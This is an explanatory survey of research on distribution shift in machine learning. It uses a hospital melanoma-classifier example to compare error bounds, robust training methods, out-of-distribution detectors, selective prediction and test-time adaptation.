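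The running time depends heavily on the class of models. For linear classifiers with d normally distributed source inputs, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a running time of about d to the power 1/ε². This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but with 100 inputs and ε = 0.1 it would mean about 10²⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues) gives faster algorithms for some small neural networks whose source inputs are bounded. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. For a single ReLU unit, which outputs the larger of its weighted input and zero, the time is exponential in 1/ε. The bounds grow rapidly with the number of layers, so they are of little use for a modern image classifier.

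### The multiaccuracy benchmark

The first requirement is weak even without shift. The best classifier then has the same error on source and target, so λ is twice opt and the guarantee allows an error of 3 × opt + ε. If the best classifier errs on 5% of images, the algorithm may return one that errs on slightly more than 15%.

Stavropoulos replaces this requirement with a limit on a quantity called shift multiaccuracy error:

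SMAE(H, h) = max over f in H of [P_T(h ≠ f) − P_S(y ≠ f)].

It is small if h disagrees with each classifier f on target data no more often than f errs on source data. Calculating it requires source labels and target inputs, but no target labels. Comparing h with the classifier that achieves λ, as in the proof of the Ben-David bound, gives

ε_T(h) ≤ SMAE(H, h) + λ.

An algorithm that returns only classifiers with an SMAE of at most ε therefore guarantees a target error of at most λ + ε. In the example without shift, this reduces the limit from 15% to 10% + ε.

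The inequality also gives a tighter bound for hospital B. Let H contain A's network and a second network that gives the opposite answers only on the new scanner's images. The two networks disagree on 20% of B's images, and the second has a source error of 5%, so the SMAE of A's network is 15%. In both the matching and the opposite world, λ is 9%. The bound is therefore 24%, which equals the error in the opposite world. The Ben-David bound for these two networks is 34%.

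For linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, Stavropoulos proves that a broad family of algorithms needs time of at least d to a power proportional to 1/ε to meet the new requirement. The family includes gradient descent and methods that compare moments.

### The assumptions that replace labels

Unlabelled images can reveal some warning signs, such as agreement rates that don't follow a line or moments that don't match. Each method still relies on an assumption about the missing labels:

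| Method | Assumption in place of target labels |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the line | The network lies on the same line as other models whose target accuracy is known |
| Agreement on the line | The line for accuracy has the same slope and intercept as the line for agreement |
| Thresholded confidence | The share of images below the confidence threshold still equals the error rate |
| Comparison with training class frequencies | The class frequencies have not changed |
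| Disagreement bound | The trained critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels |
| Testable learning, including the multiaccuracy version | Some classifier in the class has a low error on both source and target |

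## Which training methods reduce out-of-distribution errors, and by how much?

If hospital B's staff cannot defend any of these assumptions, hospital A can still try to train a network that makes fewer errors at B. Several training methods have reduced errors on new data in experiments. These gains do not guarantee a bound on the errors at B, because the two-worlds argument applies to any network, however it was trained.

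Researchers compare these methods with ordinary training on the average loss, also known as empirical risk minimisation.

### WILDS and broader training data

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts from real applications. Each dataset consists of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions. In some, the test domains are absent from the training data, while in others they are present but may be rare. For the latter, the score usually depends on performance in the worst domain.

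A low score on a new domain may only mean that its images are harder. To check this, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training data with target-domain data, where they had enough of it, and tested the new network on the same target task.

| Task | Shift | Score, ordinary training | Score with target data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a genetic change from cell images | New experimental batches | 29.9% | 39.8% |
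| Finding wheat heads in photographs | Europe to North America | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% |

The training sets stayed about the same size, so the gains of 10 to 16 points came from the kind of data and not the amount. None of the specialised methods Koh and colleagues tested did better than ordinary training on any of these three tasks.

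Broader data help because the support of the source distribution then includes more of the target inputs. In the table, though, the added data came from the target itself, which removes much of the shift. If A obtained labelled images from B's new scanner, its network would probably do better on them, but A still wouldn't know how well it would do on the next unfamiliar scanner. Broad collections can also help at places they don't include, as Tabak and colleagues found with camera traps.

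WILDS cannot show how often distribution shifts reduce accuracy, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets in which accuracy fell substantially and left out several real shifts that made little difference.

### Augmentation

Augmentation randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring them, and keeps their labels the same. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features, because the network can no longer rely on whatever the alterations change. If random colour changes resemble the differences between scanners, A's network should make fewer errors on the new scanner's images. But colour also helps doctors recognise melanomas, so strong colour changes could remove useful information.

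Style-transfer augmentation repaints training photographs with the textures of other pictures. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that adding repainted copies to a ResNet-50's ImageNet training data raised accuracy from 39.8% to 45.7% on the degraded images of ImageNet-C and from 23.8% to 27.6% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 74.6%.

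These gains depend on how well the alterations match the real shift. Koh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. A's engineers can choose alterations that imitate the scanners they know, but they can't tell whether B's new scanner differs in the same ways.

### Group distributionally robust training

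The average loss can hide a network's errors on the rare exceptions to a shortcut, such as unmarked melanomas. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore divide the training data into groups, usually one for each combination of label and shortcut, and minimise the loss of the worst group:

minimise over networks h: max over groups g of E_g[ℓ(y, h(x))].

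During training, the procedure gives more weight to the groups on which the network is currently doing worst.

With the usual training settings, the method often made little difference. A large network can fit every training example, so its average loss and worst-group loss are both already close to their minimum of zero. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent a perfect fit, with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The network then had to trade accuracy in one group against accuracy in another, so the choice of objective affected the result.

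The table gives test accuracy on the worst group for three datasets. In CelebA, gender is a shortcut for hair colour. Waterbirds shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are related, and negation words are a shortcut for contradiction.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, usual settings | Group training, usual settings | Group training, stopped early |
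|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Early stopping with ordinary training lowered worst-group accuracy to 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, so early stopping alone did not produce these gains. Group training with early stopping reduced average accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points compared with ordinary training at its usual settings.

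This method comes closest to supporting a bound. Suppose A tests its network on fresh images from each of the four combinations of diagnosis and ink mark, and the worst group has an error of 12%. Apart from sampling error, the network then errs on at most 12% of images at any hospital whose cases are a mixture of those four groups. The test establishes this limit, and training only helps lower it. The training loss cannot replace the test. On CelebA, group training with the usual settings fitted every group's training images perfectly but still had a 59% test error in the worst group.

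The new scanner's images do not belong to any of the four groups. Even if all the A-like images at B were a mixture of those groups, the error at B could still be as high as 0.8 × 12% + 20% = 29.6%.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier combines the features that the earlier layers have calculated. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that networks often learn the reliable features as well as the shortcuts, and that the last layer merely gives the shortcuts too much weight. Their method has three steps:

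1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a smaller dataset in which every group is equally common.

Their evidence includes a network trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on test images that also included mismatched backgrounds. That accuracy rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network had learned to recognise the birds.

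The next table compares worst-group accuracies. CivilComments, also part of WILDS, contains online comments to classify as toxic or not, and its groups depend on which demographics a comment mentions.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group training | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
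| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Ordinary training scored 15 points higher on Waterbirds in the last-layer retraining experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, so a method's apparent gain depends partly on how well the researchers tuned the baseline. Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

The method takes little compute because it trains only one layer, but it requires a balanced dataset with group labels. The smallest group limits the size of that dataset. If A had only 15 unmarked melanomas to spare, the dataset would contain 60 images, 15 from each of the four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that almost all competing methods also use group labels, at least to choose their settings, and that training on the labeled examples makes better use of them.

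A new last layer cannot use features that the earlier layers never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found this limit in an artificial task where an easy shortcut always matched the label and the reliable feature was much harder to learn. The gains were also smaller when the shift didn't mainly involve a known shortcut. Retraining the last layer on ordinary and repainted ImageNet photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 0.9 points, while training the whole network on the same images raised it by 5.9. For hospital A, retraining the last layer on a dataset balanced for ink marks would correct the network's reliance on ink, but not its reliance on an unnoticed property of A's scanners.

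### Invariant risk minimisation

The methods in the last two sections require someone to name the shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method meant to find it automatically from differences between training environments, such as hospitals. The method looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. If ink marks indicate melanoma more strongly at one hospital than at another, the best use of ink differs between the two, so the method should discard the ink feature.

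Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

minimise over networks Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the network's output. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in any environment. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts.

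Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green. They labelled each digit by whether it is below 5, then reversed 25% of the labels at random, so shape alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour predicts it correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Minimising the average training loss therefore favours networks that use colour.

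| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

#### When two environments are too few

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that invariant risk minimization can fail if there are too few training environments. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and d others have a relation that varies. All the features are normally distributed, and the training data are unlimited. With more than d environments, a linear classifier trained by this method ignores the varying features, under mild conditions. With d or fewer environments that differ enough from one another, the linear classifier with the lowest loss uses the varying features.

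To see why, suppose that two training hospitals mark suspicious lesions with ink and lay rulers beside them. We give each image an ink score and a ruler score, with the same random variation everywhere. The table gives the average scores for melanomas, and benign lesions have the same averages with the opposite sign.

| Hospital | Ink | Ruler | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 |
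| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the training data come only from the first two hospitals, ink and ruler each relate to melanoma differently at the two sites, but their sum has the same relation at both. The sum therefore passes the invariance test, and because it also improves predictions at both hospitals, the method selects a classifier that uses it. The sum would be badly misleading at a new hospital where doctors use ink and rulers mainly for benign lesions. Adding the third hospital to the training data solves the problem. No combination of ink and ruler has the same relation to melanoma at all three hospitals, so the method has to select a classifier that uses neither.

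For nonlinear models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a worse case. Their classifier ignores the varying features on almost all the training data but uses them everywhere else. It incurs almost no penalty, so the training objective barely separates it from the ideal classifier. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives nearly the same answers as a classifier trained the ordinary way, and if the varying features reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, it is wrong on about 97% of inputs. The theorem shows that the objective allows such a classifier, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

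Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss the right features even on very simple problems with unlimited data, and can then do worse than ordinary training.

#### The defence of invariance

Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. Their guarantee required many environments and covered only linear problems, and they could not extend it to nonlinear ones. But they argued that two environments are often enough in practice. Colored MNIST is consistent with both this argument and the later theorem, since it has two training environments and only one varying feature, colour. B's engineers don't know how many features of lesion images vary between hospitals, and there may be hundreds.

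Another response is to replace the penalty, as *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) does in tests on two versions of Colored MNIST. On one version, the test loss was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the original method and 0.73 for ordinary training. On the other, it was 0.64, while the original method's loss was 0.69, the same as random guessing. These improvements were measured on artificial data designed to contain exactly the problem that the method addresses.

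### Ordinary training under equal conditions

Researchers had reported that many methods beat ordinary training, but they had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods fairly. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. For each domain in turn, they trained networks on the dataset's other domains and tested them on the one left out. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

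They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The first uses held-out data from the training domains, the second uses a training domain left out of training, and the third uses labels from the hidden test domain, which a real user would not have. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for ordinary training and four of the eight alternatives. CORAL and MMD both train the network so that its features have similar distributions in all the training domains.

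| Method | Held-out training data | Left-out training domain | Test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group training | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No alternative beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspect that larger networks, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain most of this gain, but they did not measure each factor's effect separately.

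WILDS found a similar result on more realistic data. The specialised methods clearly helped on CivilComments, where group training raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the other datasets they brought almost no gains and some large losses. On tissue images from a new hospital, ordinary training reached 70.3% accuracy, group training 68.4%, invariant risk minimisation 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%. Results for the same method varied by 6 to 8 percentage points between runs, so repeating the experiment could easily change the order of the methods.

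The specialised methods may still be useful despite these comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their result does not refute earlier work, because other methods might also benefit from better networks and tuning. Koh and colleagues point out that most of the methods were designed for other problems, and they expected later methods to make better use of the many domains in WILDS.

How researchers choose settings explains part of the disagreement over invariant risk minimisation. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, the method reached 70.2% accuracy, against 58.5% for ordinary training, when the researchers chose settings using test-domain labels. When they used held-out training data instead, it reached 51.8%, against 52.0% for ordinary training. The method could produce a better network, but a user without test-domain labels would not have known which network that was.

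#### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says that DomainBed traced most earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who introduced DomainBed, drew a weaker conclusion, but recent results show that the baseline still matters.

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ordinary training averaged 83.8% accuracy on PACS and invariant risk minimisation averaged 81.1%. SAGM, a newer method that favours parameter settings where small changes do little harm, averaged 86.4%. That is 2.6 points above ordinary training in the same paper, but only 0.7 points above the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached with ordinary training in 2020.

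*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average gains of about 2 to 4 points for its own method on three DomainBed datasets. Ordinary training averaged only 62.2% on PACS in this comparison. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and held out photographs for testing, the new method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and invariant risk minimisation 95.2%. They explain that photographs resemble the network's pretraining data, which leaves little room for improvement. This experiment doesn't show whether the method would still improve results on cartoons and sketches after fine-tuning.

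Larger pretrained models leave even less room for improvement. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used features from CLIP, which learns to match images with text, and from DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone. Giving the classifier information about each image's style usually improved on ordinary training, but the gain was small or absent for the largest models. One of the models averaged 98.6% on PACS, a benchmark on which carefully tuned networks had scored about 86% five years earlier.

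### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP can classify images without training on the task by comparing each image with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the best match. On new versions of ImageNet, it is much more accurate than networks trained on ImageNet that have the same accuracy on the original test set. It therefore lies above the line that relates original accuracy to new accuracy for those networks.

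CLIP differs from those networks in its training data, its use of captions and its training objective. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these explanations separately and concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of the large gain in robustness. Replacing captioned ImageNet photographs with photographs from YFCC, a large web collection, changed the robustness substantially. The captions, the objective and the size of the training set each failed to explain the gain. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question, although it cited other experiments that also point to the diversity of the images.

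CLIP's robustness does not seem to come mainly from training on images similar to the test images. CLIP's training images came from across the web and may have included many more sketches than ImageNet does, so sketches used as test images may not have been out of distribution for it. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested this explanation by removing the training images that were more similar to the test images than anything in ImageNet was. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than comparable ImageNet networks.

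Near-copies of the test images therefore cannot explain CLIP's results on their own. But removing the closest matches to a sketch of a dog may leave many other sketches in the training data, so sketches as a whole may not have been new to the model.

This matters if hospital A wants to start from a large pretrained model. If the pretraining data include images from many skin scanners, the model may do well at hospital B, and that helps the model's users whether or not B's images count as out of distribution. But a high score on sketches is poor evidence of how well the model will perform on images from a scanner absent from the pretraining data, and A's staff may be unable to find out what those data contain.

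### Averaging weights before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on A's images usually makes it more accurate at A but can make it less robust elsewhere. Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). Let θ₀ be the model's weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ its weights afterwards. The final model uses

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than the original.

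The aim of averaging the two models is to keep some of the pretrained model's robustness and most of what was learned by fine-tuning on A. A linear classifier illustrates how this might work. Suppose the pretrained model scores a lesion by its shape alone, as r, while the fine-tuned model uses 2r + m, where m is 1 for an ink mark and −1 for none. At a hospital that never uses ink, the fine-tuned model misses melanomas with r below 0.5. The average of the two models, 1.5r + 0.5m, misses only those with r below 0.33.

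If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their outputs. This equivalence doesn't hold for deep networks in general, so averaging two good networks could produce a bad one. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy still stayed high along the straight line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that this method can improve out-of-distribution accuracy without reducing accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution. The paper also applies it to language models, which then solved more mathematics problems within a given number of attempts, but this is a different benefit from robustness to distribution shift.

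The gain depends on the pretrained model being good at something that fine-tuning damages. If neither model has learned to recognise melanomas in the new scanner's images, there is no reason to expect their average to do so. A's staff also have to choose α. They can measure its effect on A's images, but finding the best value for B requires labels they don't have.

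## What do detection, abstention, adaptation and fallback add once a model is running?

Hospital B's staff can still reduce the harm from errors after training. They can use a detector to flag images unlike those from Hospital A, and a confidence threshold to withhold doubtful answers. Software can adjust the network to B's images as they arrive. When the network's answer seems unreliable, a fallback such as a dermatologist's diagnosis can replace it.

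### How detectors score an image

An out-of-distribution detector tries to distinguish familiar images, which come from the source distribution, from unfamiliar ones, which don't. It gives each image a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Many detectors use only quantities that a trained classifier already calculates, so the classifier doesn't need retraining.

The simplest score is softmax confidence. A classifier calculates a number z_k, called a logit, for each class k and converts the logits into probabilities:

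p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The detector flags an image if the network's largest class probability is low. The network is often confident about unfamiliar images, and the detector misses those.

An energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

energy = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k).

Familiar images tend to have low energy. Suppose one image has logits of 10 and 5 and another has logits of 2 and −3. Both have a softmax confidence of 99.3%, but their energies are about −10 and −2, so an energy detector could flag the second image and accept the first.

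Other detectors measure distance in feature space. The features φ(x) are the numbers that the network passes to its last layer. The Mahalanobis distance from an image to class c is

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of the class's features and Σ is their covariance. The score is the distance to the nearest class. Dividing by the covariance makes unusual changes count for more. If a feature normally varies by 0.1, a change of 0.5 adds 25 to the distance, but if it normally varies by 1, the same change adds only 0.25. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the closest stored training images.

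An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, often from different random seeds. *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) measures an ensemble's disagreement as the gap between its highest and lowest outputs. If five networks give a lesion melanoma probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%, the gap is 80 percentage points. The networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar data, so the gap can help detect such data, but it misses any errors that the networks share.

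### Results near to and far from the training data

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares detectors on images from classes absent from the training data. It groups these images into near and far sets, with the near sets harder to tell from the training images.

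| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| ASH, which prunes and rescales the features | 78.2% | 95.7% | 75.3% | 78.5% |

ASH was the best of these detectors on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The gap between near and far datasets on ImageNet comes partly from the benchmark's design, because Zhang and colleagues sorted those datasets by how difficult they were for detectors, rather than by content as they did for CIFAR-10.

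Newer detectors still do better on far images than on near ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector based on CLIP-style models of images and text. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its AUROC was 84.2% on NINCO, a near set, and 96.7% on Textures, a far one. When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassified 61% of the other group on NINCO and 18% on Textures.

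Some detectors also learn from examples of unfamiliar images, which can make their test results misleading. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared two tests. The usual test fits the detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and scores it on the other half. Their stricter test fits it on other unfamiliar datasets and scores it on one it hasn't been fitted on. The table gives average AUROC over several networks.

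| Detector | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to unfamiliar images | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear fit to 13 summary scores | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, fitting the detector to all the features appeared to add 9.8 points, but the gain was only 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on a new dataset than a detector that had used no unfamiliar images. Lee and Kang found that the number of parameters mattered little. The gains shrank most when the detector had information about which familiar class an image resembled, because it could then learn to recognise a particular dataset. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem. If A's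 engineers fitted a detector to images from one unfamiliar scanner, they would therefore need to test it on images from another.

Even that test would not settle what "unfamiliar" means. The new scanner's images show the same two classes as A's, whereas these benchmarks test whether a detector flags new classes. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, blurred or restyled photographs of known classes count as familiar, so a detector loses points for flagging them. All the methods they tested did much worse in this setting. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a detector would flag the new scanner's images.

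A more accurate classifier does not necessarily make a better detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training. Detection tended to improve with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of ordinary training (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, which is better evidence that extra accuracy stops helping than that it does much harm. The best detector also depended on the training method, so A would have to retest its detector after retraining the classifier.

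### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data. The algorithm must classify familiar inputs correctly and give all others the extra label "unfamiliar". If α is the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, the risk of a detector h is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

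where R_in and R_out are its average losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk available in its class of detectors. It must do so at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

The training data contain no information about α, so the algorithm returns the same detector whatever α is. The expected risk of that detector changes along a straight line as α changes. The lowest possible risk must therefore also follow a straight line:

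min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out.

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. It fails when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Suppose blurred images make up 20% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and a detector can sort all the others perfectly. If α is the share of all images that are unfamiliar, flagging the blurred images gives an error of 0.2 × (1 − α), while accepting them gives 0.5 × α. When 10% of images are unfamiliar, accepting the blurred ones is better, because the error is 5% instead of 18%. When half are unfamiliar, flagging them is better, because the error is 10% instead of 25%. The right-hand side of the condition is zero, because accepting everything makes no mistakes on familiar images and flagging everything makes none on unfamiliar ones. The left-hand side is 10% when α is one half, so the two sides are not equal.

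Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping distributions if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input and contains detectors that accept arbitrarily many inputs. Because the VC dimension is finite, some split of a large enough set of inputs into familiar and unfamiliar will cause every detector in the class to make mistakes, and the best compromise between the two kinds of mistake again depends on α.

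For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, since each pixel has a limited number of values. However, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar impossibility result for AUROC that also covers finite sets of inputs if they are large enough. With a VC dimension of one million for comparisons between scores, the threshold is below a billion possible inputs, and there are vastly more possible photographs of skin than that.

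Detection becomes learnable if the unfamiliar data are restricted. When there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each of them, a single detector can come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss on both the familiar data and every unfamiliar distribution allowed alongside it. Fang and colleagues argue that this condition is realistic when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style, which agrees with the better results on images far from the familiar data. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

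Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker definition of learnability that lets the number of training examples needed vary from case to case without a common limit. Several of the negative results then become positive. Detection can therefore succeed with enough data, but B's staff wouldn't know how much their case needed.

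### A limit on false alarms

Split conformal calibration can limit how often a detector flags familiar images. With 999 calibration images from A and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 950th lowest unfamiliarity score. By the rank argument, a new image from A exceeds it with probability at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets. Calibration cannot limit how many unfamiliar images the detector misses, because it uses none.

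Suppose hospital B uses this threshold and sends flagged images to a dermatologist. The classifier still errs on 5% of A-like images, and we assume that alarms on these images are independent of its errors. The detector accepts 95% of the A-like images, which is 76% of all B's images, and the classifier is wrong on 3.8% of all images within that group. Let c be the share of the new scanner's images that the detector catches. If the classifier is wrong about every image that slips through, its error rate on accepted images is

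(3.8% + 20% × (1 − c)) / (76% + 20% × (1 − c)).

| New-scanner images caught | Images sent to the dermatologist | Worst-case error on accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 14% | 16.0% |
| 0% | 4% | 24.8% |

No data from A can show which row applies. A detector that catches none of the new scanner's images makes the worst case slightly worse than the 24% without a detector, because it removes only A-like images. Whether alarms are independent of errors on A-like images matters less. If the alarms missed all of those errors, the first and last rows would rise to 7.7% and 25%.

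Unlabelled images from B would help to estimate c, because c depends only on the images. If the staff know which images come from the new scanner, they can count the alarms on them. But they could then send all of that scanner's images to the dermatologist instead. They would refer 20% of images rather than 22%, and the error on the rest would be 5%. A detector is more useful for changes that nobody has recorded, and for those c is unknown.

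### Selective prediction

A classifier with selective prediction answers only when its confidence is high enough, to avoid wrong answers on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. An obvious melanoma from the new scanner may not need a second opinion, even though an ambiguous lesion photographed at A may need one.

Suppose A's staff choose a threshold and then test it on 10,000 fresh images. The system withholds its answer on 1,000 images, including 300 of the 500 that the classifier gets wrong. That leaves 200 errors among 9,000 answers, or 2.2%. Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.3 percentage points, so with 95% confidence the error rate on answered images at A is at most 3.5%.

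At B, the result depends on how confident the network is in its answers on the new scanner's images. If its confidence is low on all of them, the system withholds 28% of its answers, and the error on the rest stays at 2.2%. If the network is confident and wrong on all of them, the system answers 92% of B's images and errs on 23.5% of those. Raising the threshold withholds more doubtful answers at A, but cannot remove a wrong answer given with full confidence.

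### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation changes the network itself using unlabelled images as they arrive. One method updates the averages that many networks subtract from their features. Suppose a feature has the value 4 for every melanoma and 0 for every benign lesion. Melanomas make up 2% of A's cases, so the feature's average is 0.08. The network subtracts this average and classifies the lesion as melanoma if the result is above 2.

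Suppose another hospital uses only a scanner that adds 3 to every value, and 10% of its cases are melanomas. Without adaptation, benign lesions score 2.92 and the network classifies every lesion as a melanoma. Adaptation subtracts the new average, 3.4, which gives −0.4 for benign lesions and 3.6 for melanomas, so the network classifies every lesion correctly.

The same adjustment can make a working network fail. At a specialist clinic with A's scanner, 60% of lesions might be melanomas, and the original network would classify them all correctly. The clinic's average is 2.4 because melanomas are more common there, but the method adjusts for it as if the scanner had changed. Each melanoma then scores only 1.6, and the network misses every one.

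Another method, entropy minimisation, adjusts the network so that its predictions become more confident. For two classes, let z be the difference between the logits and p the probability of the first class. The entropy and its slope are

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) and dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

Lowering the entropy moves z further from zero, whether z is positive or negative. Adapting to each image therefore reinforces the network's current answer, even if that answer is wrong. This can help if most answers are right and the images share useful features. But a network that misses every melanoma by confidently answering "benign" for all images also has almost no entropy.

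*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested leading adaptation methods over long periods on images whose corruptions kept changing. All but one of the methods eventually left the network less accurate than one that never adapted. Regularly resetting the adapting network to its original weights worked at least as well as the methods tested.

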